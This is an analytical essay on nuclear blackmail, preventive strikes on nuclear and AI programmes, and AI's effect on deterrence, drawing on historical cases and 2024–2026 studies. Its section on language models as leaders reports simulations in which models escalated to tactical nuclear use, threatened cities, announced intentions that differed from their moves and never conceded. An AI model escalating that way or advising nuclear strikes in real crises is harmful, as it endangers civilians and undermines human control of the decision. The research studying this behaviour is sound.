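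Sceptics point to Kennedy's caution. The United States had nearly eight warheads for every Soviet one, but he still made a trade because even a few explosions in American cities would have been too many. In 1982 six of his former advisers, including McNamara, wrote that the crisis had shown how insignificant nuclear superiority was. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, attribute the same conclusion to Kennedy and argue that believers in superiority confuse deterrence with compellence. Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, objects in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that Kroenig has not answered the old argument about mutually assured destruction, which holds that being able to kill more people than the enemy can adds little when each side can destroy the other.

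McNamara also came to doubt that anyone can manage such a crisis, and the events of 27 October support him. Kennedy did not know about the torpedoes or the warheads in Cuba, and Khrushchev did not control the officers who shot down the U-2, so neither leader knew the risk he was running, whereas both sides know it in the example. Leaders who think they are raising the risk to 5 percent may be raising it to 30. This uncertainty is the main objection to brinkmanship as a policy, and it applies whichever side is stronger.

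### Counting threats

A single crisis can fit several explanations, so political scientists have tried to compare many crises. Two studies published in the same journal in January 2013 had apparently opposite results.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examines compellent threats backed by military force between 1918 and 2001. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, an Arms Control Association review of their later book, gives the main figures for 210 threats. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in ten of the about 50 threats they made, or 20 percent, while states without them succeeded in 32 percent. When nuclear states threatened countries without nuclear weapons, they succeeded 16 percent of the time. These numbers are small, so the gap could be partly chance. But Sechser and Fuhrmann claim only that nuclear states are no more successful than others,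 and nothing in the figures suggests otherwise.

Kroenig compared states that both had nuclear weapons. South Asian Voices notes that his 52 cases come from only 20 crises between 1945 and 2001. He counted each pair of opponents in a crisis twice, once from each side, so the cases are far from 52 independent tests. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, he estimates that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely than inferior states to achieve their basic goals.

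| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| A case is | a demand backed by a military threat | a crisis between two nuclear states, seen from one side |
| Number of cases | 210 | 52, from 20 crises |
| Comparison | states with nuclear weapons and states without | the side with the larger arsenal and the side with the smaller |
| Success means | the target complied | the state achieved its basic goals |
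| Finding | 20% for nuclear states, 32% for others | superior side over ten times likelier to succeed |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data include many demands on weak countries over matters for which nobody would expect a nuclear attack, such as the American demands on North Vietnam in 1964. Few of the threats mentioned nuclear weapons, and *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book, notes that states have rarely combined an explicit nuclear threat with a compellent one. They are therefore testing whether merely owning the bomb makes a state's demands more persuasive. Kroenig's crises all involve two nuclear states, so the danger of nuclear war was always present. A state in his data can also succeed by keeping what it already had, which is closer to deterrence. Both findings could be true if the bomb is of little use for making demands on countries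 without it but a larger arsenal helps a state stand firm against a nuclear rival.

Both datasets, like other counts of threats, omit targets that gave way before anyone threatened them. Stronger states may also demand more. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example of 500 crises in which strong states demand 90 percent of what is in dispute and 500 in which weak states demand 30 percent. Half the demands in each group succeed, so the success rates are equal, but strong states gain three times as much from each success. Low success rates for nuclear states are therefore weak evidence that nuclear weapons give no leverage.

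Kroenig made a different complaint on Duck of Minerva. He called his rivals' work less than careful and said that the older crisis records he had used, unlike their new dataset, had "stood the test of time". But when Higgins and colleagues re-analysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority*, they found that the effect of nuclear superiority disappears under reasonable changes to the coding or the statistical model. In their analysis, having an assured second-strike capability matters instead.

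*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) argues that both camps neglect how crises begin. Before he sent missiles to Cuba, Khrushchev knew roughly how far his arsenal lagged behind the American one. A state that starts a crisis knowing this has already taken the other side's arsenal into account, so the arsenal alone is unlikely to change its mind. A large nuclear advantage should matter more against a state that did not anticipate a nuclear threat. Their earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that different nuclear crises follow different logics, which would explain why the results change so easily with the choice of cases.

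Richard Betts's *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) presents case histories of Cold War crises from the Berlin blockade onwards, including those over Korea, the Taiwan Strait, Suez, Cuba and the Middle East. The nuclear threats American presidents made were mostly vague. Betts concluded that the presidents were not consciously bluffing, but were not prepared to face the consequences if the threats failed either. He also argued that nuclear superiority did not make such threats safe even in the 1950s, because American leaders already feared Soviet bombers. A table of wins and losses would list several of these episodes as successes without showing that the president was unprepared for the threat to fail.

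On balance, the record offers little support for the idea that a big lead in nuclear weapons lets a state force concessions from others, and somewhat more for the idea that it helps a state defend what it already has. How far this applies to AI depends on why nuclear threats fail. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that they fail because nuclear weapons are not useful for conquest and using them to punish a rival would have serious consequences for the attacker. An AI system that could repeatedly shut down a rival's ports for a day at a time might let a state punish without such consequences. Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory would then predict more successful blackmail than nuclear weapons have produced, provided that the victim could not retaliate severely.

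### Language models as leaders

No nuclear crisis has ended in nuclear war, so historians have no failures to compare with the successes. Researchers have begun to simulate crises in which language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders. Governments are also starting to use these models in defence work, so how the models behave in a crisis also matters in itself.

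*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations of eight imaginary nations, with one model controlling all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each model ran ten times in each of three starting situations. All the models escalated, often in sudden jumps, and all built up their armed forces. Nuclear strikes were rare among models trained to be helpful and harmless. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and strikes made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions. They made up about 7 percent of actions for a version of GPT-4 without that training.

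Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a much more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The game's two rival powers loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. One has 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Three models played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

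At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic strike, which would hit cities, in 76 percent. When one side took a nuclear step, including signalling, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

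| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Games in which it used tactical weapons | Games in which it reached all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 7% |

Nuclear superiority alone gave no advantage in these games either. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had 57 percent of the two sides' nuclear power but lost every game against the other models, which had learned that it would not use its weapons. When a scenario had a deadline, after which the side behind would lose, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won most of its games. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look safe. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

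The game's rules partly explain why players used nuclear weapons. Territory decided who won, and each turn it shifted towards the side that had escalated further. Threats against cities had little effect on territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. A player trying to win under these rules had good reason to use nuclear weapons, and the scoring did not count civilian deaths.

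Payne also included random accidents, which could raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps but never lower it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted online, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games. Payne reports that two of the three all-out wars happened because an accident escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. The 14 percent in the table therefore reflects random accidents as well as the model's choices. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game.

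League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed the game and got a very different result from Payne's. Their models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The models avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. In these games, the instruction mattered more than the extra weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say whether the aims or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's games.

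Models choose nuclear threats or nuclear use less often in single decisions than in long games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 situations written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the situations about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended actual use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. When asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of questions. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) adds that models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States.

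The language of a question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which one side has a nuclear monopoly and wins outright if it launches. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple adjustments that needed little expertise reduced escalation in a 14-day game.

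### From simulated leaders to real ones

These experiments can show how a particular model behaves under particular rules and how easily its behaviour changes, but not what a government would do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat games between models as a study of human crises. Models learn from published writing on strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Official statements also exaggerate how ready states are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while the doubts leaders express in private seldom reach the training data.

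Payne hopes that simulations will become useful for studying strategy once researchers have checked them against human behaviour. He cites an earlier check of this kind, in which models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. But experts playing a game do not face the risk to their own cities that leaders do, and Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that clearly influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame that relies on language models should inform policy without an auditable case that it is safe to use, and that such games are better for finding faults in the models than for predicting wars.

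Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to influence a crisis as an adviser than as a commander. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing systems could make human decisions worse by reinforcing people's blind spots, overwhelming them with information and speeding up escalation. This is a forecast, and a good AI adviser might instead improve decisions. It could have reminded Kennedy's staff that a plane was due to fly near Siberia.

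The risk from speed is harder to dismiss, because speed affects everyone in a crisis whether or not the AI's advice is good. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) notes that the superpowers got through the Cold War partly because their leaders had hours to decide and ways to talk to each other, such as the hotline set up after the Cuban crisis. AI could shorten that time, since a government that expects its rival to act within minutes will feel pressure to do the same. Kennedy, who did not know that nuclear warheads were already in Cuba, leaned towards an air strike on the first day of the crisis and settled on the blockade only after days of argument.

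## Attacks on nuclear programmes, and whether AI projects would be attacked

Kennedy wanted missiles removed from Cuba that had already been built, but a government can also act earlier, by attacking a rival's laboratories and factories before they produce a dangerous capability. No government has disclosed an attack meant to stop another country from developing advanced AI, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Governments have considered more of these attacks than they have carried out, and several of those they carried out delayed the programme without ending it.

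### Two attacks on China that never happened

In the early 1960s American officials expected China to test an atomic bomb soon, and Kennedy thought seriously about preventing it. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also examined air strikes, sabotage and a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

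State Department planners doubted that a Chinese bomb would change much, because China could hardly use it without inviting its own destruction. They also thought an attack might miss important sites and would delay China's programme by a few years at most. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, though they were willing to discuss a joint one with the Soviet Union. China tested its first bomb a month later.

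The planners were right to worry about missing important sites. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and were watching a plant at Baotou that they mistook for a plutonium reactor. The Chinese bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, so bombing Baotou would not have stopped the test. The United States also found that it could tolerate a Chinese bomb, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

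By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and had fallen out with the Soviet Union. In March Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on the border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Similar hints reached other governments and the press, and American officials made it known that they opposed an attack.

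Historians disagree about whether Moscow meant the threat. China's leaders took it seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. They had also agreed to talks about the border, so the threat probably worked as compellence. But talks were a modest demand, and China kept its bombs. Attacking would have been very risky for the Soviet Union, since even one surviving Chinese bomb might have destroyed a Soviet city and China's army could have fought a long war. The threat also added to China's fear of the Soviet Union, which helped push China towards the United States.

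### Osirak, Stuxnet and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not want to wait, partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

Supporters of the attack on Osirak credit it with delaying an Iraqi bomb, while critics say that it drove Iraq to build in secret. Neither side can show what Iraq would have done with the reactor. French technicians and international inspectors would have been there, so it would have been a poor place to produce plutonium in secret. After the attack, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a hidden programme to enrich uranium, and foreign intelligence services missed most of it. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when its defeat in the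 Gulf War let inspectors find the programme and dismantle it.

Israel's destruction of a reactor in Syria in 2007 had a clearer result, since Syria neither rebuilt it nor retaliated. Israel did not admit to the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president to do nothing.

Secrecy also helped the attackers behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it, though neither has officially said so. It targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges separated uranium by spinning it at high speed. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so the worm probably arrived on a portable drive. It spread using several zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. It made centrifuges spin too fast and then far too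 slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

Stuxnet probably wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them, and estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. The worm also escaped and infected around 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with enrichment. After researchers published their analysis, Iran could look for the flaws it exploited and repair them, so its makers could not simply use it again. But the attack did not start a war, and for some time the Iranians seem to have blamed faulty equipment.

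Israel later attacked Iran openly, on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined nine days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, but had never let inspectors see it.

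The inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites since. They last estimated Iran's most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. That figure is for the day the attack began, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

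On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The attackers had wider aims than in 2025, but nuclear sites were among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Arab countries, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Estimates of deaths across the region range from about 9,000 to 15,000.

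In November 2026 the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan. That month the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran has not tested a bomb, and rebuilding its plants would take time. But the attackers now know less about Iran's uranium than they did before June 2025, which gives them a reason to attack again.

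### When states attack, and what they gain

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, other countries' nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack or consider it when they had fought the other country before, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. In a 2011 study, they found that attacks can delay a nuclear programme but are of limited use for stopping one.

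Those conditions help to explain which governments consider attacking, but whether a government goes ahead seems to depend more on how the target could retaliate.

| Case | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What the other side did | What happened to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | No | Considered an attack and dropped it | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
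| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Yes, a few | Hinted at an attack | China agreed to border talks and kept its bombs |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | No | Bombed a reactor | Iraq started a larger, secret programme |
| Stuxnet and Iran, about 2009–10 | No | Sabotaged centrifuges | Iran replaced them |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025–26 | No | Bombed nuclear sites in two wars | Most known enrichment plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for |

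All the countries attacked in these cases lacked nuclear weapons and were much weaker militarily than their attackers. China in 1964 had no bomb either, but it had a huge army and, at least on paper, an alliance with the Soviet Union. Five cases cannot prove a rule, especially as governments may have kept other plans secret. But they suggest that an attack on an AI project in the United States or China would be much harder to order than one on Iraq or Iran, because the United States and China have nuclear weapons and large conventional forces.

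The political conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified fit an American attack on China better than a Chinese attack on the United States. The two countries fought each other in Korea and their interests diverge widely, but only China has a highly autocratic government. Results about reactors are weak evidence about data centres, and the dataset ends in 2000.

### What would make an attack on an AI project worthwhile

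Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, could start a preventive war. They wrote for RAND, an American research institute. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables on which their answer depends:

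- the shift in the balance of power that leaders expect, including how large, fast and lasting it would be
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

"Conflict" in this list includes blackmail, since it covers a rival that would make excessive demands once it was stronger.

As a rough illustration, suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead and exploited it. The government sees a 50 percent chance that the rival will gain the lead and a 60 percent chance that the rival would then exploit it, and it thinks an attack would work half the time. Attacking would then reduce its expected loss by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. If attacking also carries a 20 percent risk of a nuclear war in which the government would lose 100, it holds back, because the expected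 loss from war is 20.

But if the government becomes 90 percent sure that the lead will arrive, the attack is worth 27 and the government goes ahead. If the rival then spreads out its data centres so that an attack would work only a quarter of the time, the attack is worth 13.5 and the government holds back again. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

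Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

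They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, whereas the usual view is that the state that is behind attacks the leader. The finding makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may be able to use it in the attack, while a state that is behind must attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. The United States did not attack to keep its atomic monopoly, but this is weak evidence against the finding because it had so few bombs.

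### The belief behind a race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who wants the United States to race for superintelligence should expect the race to provoke an attack. They reason from two assumptions made by supporters of a race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper does not try to show that superintelligence is near or that it would be decisive.

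If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. A full-scale attack on the United States would be suicidal, but they might launch a limited attack on data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. The United States might not reply with nuclear weapons, since it would also want to avoid a nuclear war. China and Russia might therefore prefer the risk of nuclear retaliation to certain and permanent inferiority. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but in Fearon's terms it would be preventive.

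In their view the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions, and they find a problem with each:

- Its rivals have not understood what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- It can hide how close it is. But a project this large would show in its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
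- Its rivals think they may win, so they prefer to keep racing. But then the race is close, and the United States has no spare time to make its system safe.

The weakest step is the reply to the first condition. It works only if the United States wants superintelligence purely for defence against a rival that is already racing. A government might also race because it wants the advantage for itself, or because it expects its rival to start racing later. The argument also shows only that the rival would have a motive to attack. Stalin had such a motive during the American atomic monopoly but had no good way to act on it.

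Katzke and Futerman propose that both states hold back, and they describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in nine.

The result depends on the low value they give to winning alone. They set it at 2 because they think the winner would still face war, loss of control over its own AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A government that valued winning alone at 12 should race whatever its rival did. Disagreements about the race are therefore often about how safe it would be to win.

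### Do leaders believe it?

*The Manhattan Trap* describes what would follow if leaders held a particular belief, so it is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the likelihood of an attack. That likelihood depends largely on how many leaders hold the belief.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons both to doubt that AI projects would be attacked and to worry that they might be. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyber-attacks might not be enough to destroy a rival's programme. The leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

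On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also point to Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war even if nobody tried to attack a data centre.

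AI is also harder to measure than missiles or aircraft, and one government may not know that another has broken into its networks. The two may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

The argument that leaders will dismiss the idea is weaker than it was. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the slogan doesn't show that he believes the loser will be at the winner's mercy, and many people who think AI is important expect it to work more like electricity than like a bomb.

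There are good arguments for that milder view. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that first-mover advantages in war are easy to overstate, because opponents adapt and AGI would face many of the obstacles that make decisive victories between great powers rare. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which could sometimes prove unworkable. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley.

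The CNAS study still expects the race to increase the risk of military conflict. It divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to get it, one has it alone, and both have it. A preventive attack would make most sense in the middle two phases, but CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. A government might then attack too early or wait too long.

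CNAS also recommends a simulated crisis in which American officials would work out when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. This is advice to plan, and many such plans are never carried out. But it shows that American analysts take seriously an attack by the country many people think is ahead, which is the kind Burdette and Demelash thought more likely.

### What players did in simulated crises

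*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that tested how Americans playing policy roles might react to a race to AGI. Participants advised the president at a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learned that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then reported crossing a threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and asked for the government's help.

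Participants spent much of their time discussing whether to believe these claims, because they had no quick way to check them. Many of the measures they favoured were domestic, such as investing capital, relaxing energy rules and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They argued about exactly how the United States would suffer if China developed AGI first, and they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage.

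Participants who thought the first mover would gain a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried most about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

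Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another game, a board game about the AI race in which teams represent governments and technology companies. Teams playing governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. Katzke and Futerman cite this game as evidence for their argument.

Games like these are weak evidence about how often real governments would attack. Players risk nothing, and they know from the scenario that the technology is real, which real leaders would find hardest to know. The RAND result is more useful because it compares people facing the same scenario. Those who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage accepted more danger, as one would expect from Burdette and Demelash's variables.

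### Data centres as targets

Data centres have already been attacked in a war. At the start of March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three sites in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged its infrastructure (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The Associated Press also reported damage to three sites (Chan, *Iran’s revenge*, 2026).

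The attacks interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. They are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because such centres support enemy military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's AI model Claude. Nobody has established whether the strikes affected this work.

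In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). In September Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026), and some customers had permanently lost their data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

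Iran was already at war, and it hit commercial sites that it accused of helping its enemy fight. These were not preventive attacks meant to stop anyone from building a more powerful AI, but they show how exposed data centres are. Data centres are large and easy to find, and their fences and cameras protect them only from intruders on the ground. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, pointed out that an attacker can shut one down just by destroying some of its cooling equipment. He expects more such attacks as AI becomes more important.

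Stopping a national AI programme would take far more than shutting down three sites. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses a computer model to estimate how much time an attacker could gain by destroying a rival's computing power. The model starts from forecasts of each country's computing power and how fast its software will improve. It then removes the computing power an attack would destroy and calculates how much later the rival would reach superintelligence.

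Destroying even 90 percent of a country's computing power would matter little, because so much more is on the way. Suppose a country has 1 unit of computing power and triples it every year. If an attack leaves it with 0.1 units but its suppliers still deliver the 2 units due over the next year, it will end that year with 2.1 units instead of 3. It will then be only about four months behind, compared with about two years right after the attack.

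Attacking the chip factories gains much more time, because there are few of them and they take years to replace. But it works best before a country has installed the chips it needs, when there is little proof that the danger is real. The largest delays come from destroying new data centres as fast as the rival builds them, which would mean continuous war. Delays in the model's scenarios range from roughly one to five years, but are no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

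A defender can also recover some of the lost time by taking over the surviving computers and giving them to its leading company. In the model, this nearly cancels the effect of a large one-time attack on both data centres and chip factories. After a small attack, the leading company can have more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. These results depend heavily on growth forecasts that could be wrong, and the model leaves out other targets, such as power stations and researchers. But the results fit the nuclear cases, in which Iraq and Iran responded to attacks by rebuilding or by starting again in secret.

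The model is part of a debate about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal to deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, but it is also relevant to who could carry out an attack. China has the stronger motive because it is behind the United States in computing power, but *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* concludes that a Chinese attack looks almost infeasible. China would have to hit more targets than the United States would, with forces less able to strike across an ocean. Destroying the factories that make America's chips would also hurt China, which still depends on some of them.

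A state in that position could take the less drastic step of stealing the AI. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to do this if China gets AGI first. Theft does not threaten anyone's cities, and it shortens the lead that makes an attack tempting. The leading state would naturally try to prevent theft by cutting its systems off from outside networks, watching its staff and concentrating the work in a few places. But as Katzke and Futerman point out, rivals have more reason to attack a project they cannot steal from, and concentrating the work makes it easier to hit.

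## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

A nuclear arsenal helps protect a state from blackmail as well as from attack. Sam Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. To blackmail a nuclear power over something vital, a first mover would probably need to be able to prevent it from retaliating.

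Some writers expect AI to let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He imagined robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, along with much better sensors. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the only state with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

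James Fearon, who described the commitment problem, disagrees. His essay *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its enemy's weapons first or by building an almost perfect defence, and that AI is unlikely to make either possible. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are also doubtful but less sure than Fearon. They add a third possible way to escape retaliation, which is to cut off the enemy's orders to retaliate.

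### How good a first strike would have to be

Strategists call an attack that destroys an enemy's whole nuclear arsenal a splendid first strike. If the enemy has 300 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance, *p*, of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is *p*³⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
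| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | about 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | about 74% |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | about 90% |

An attacker that destroys each launcher with 99 percent probability would therefore expect three to survive. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, its chance of missing any given launcher could be no higher than about 1 in 2,800. It would also have to be that reliable the first time, because nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's arsenal. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the odds of success reliably, since thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody has real data on how often they would.

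The surviving launchers may also differ greatly in firepower. One may be a truck with a single missile, while another is a submarine with as many as 200 warheads.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find, and Britain relies on them entirely. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and the ocean is already noisy. Nuclear-powered submarines are also so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

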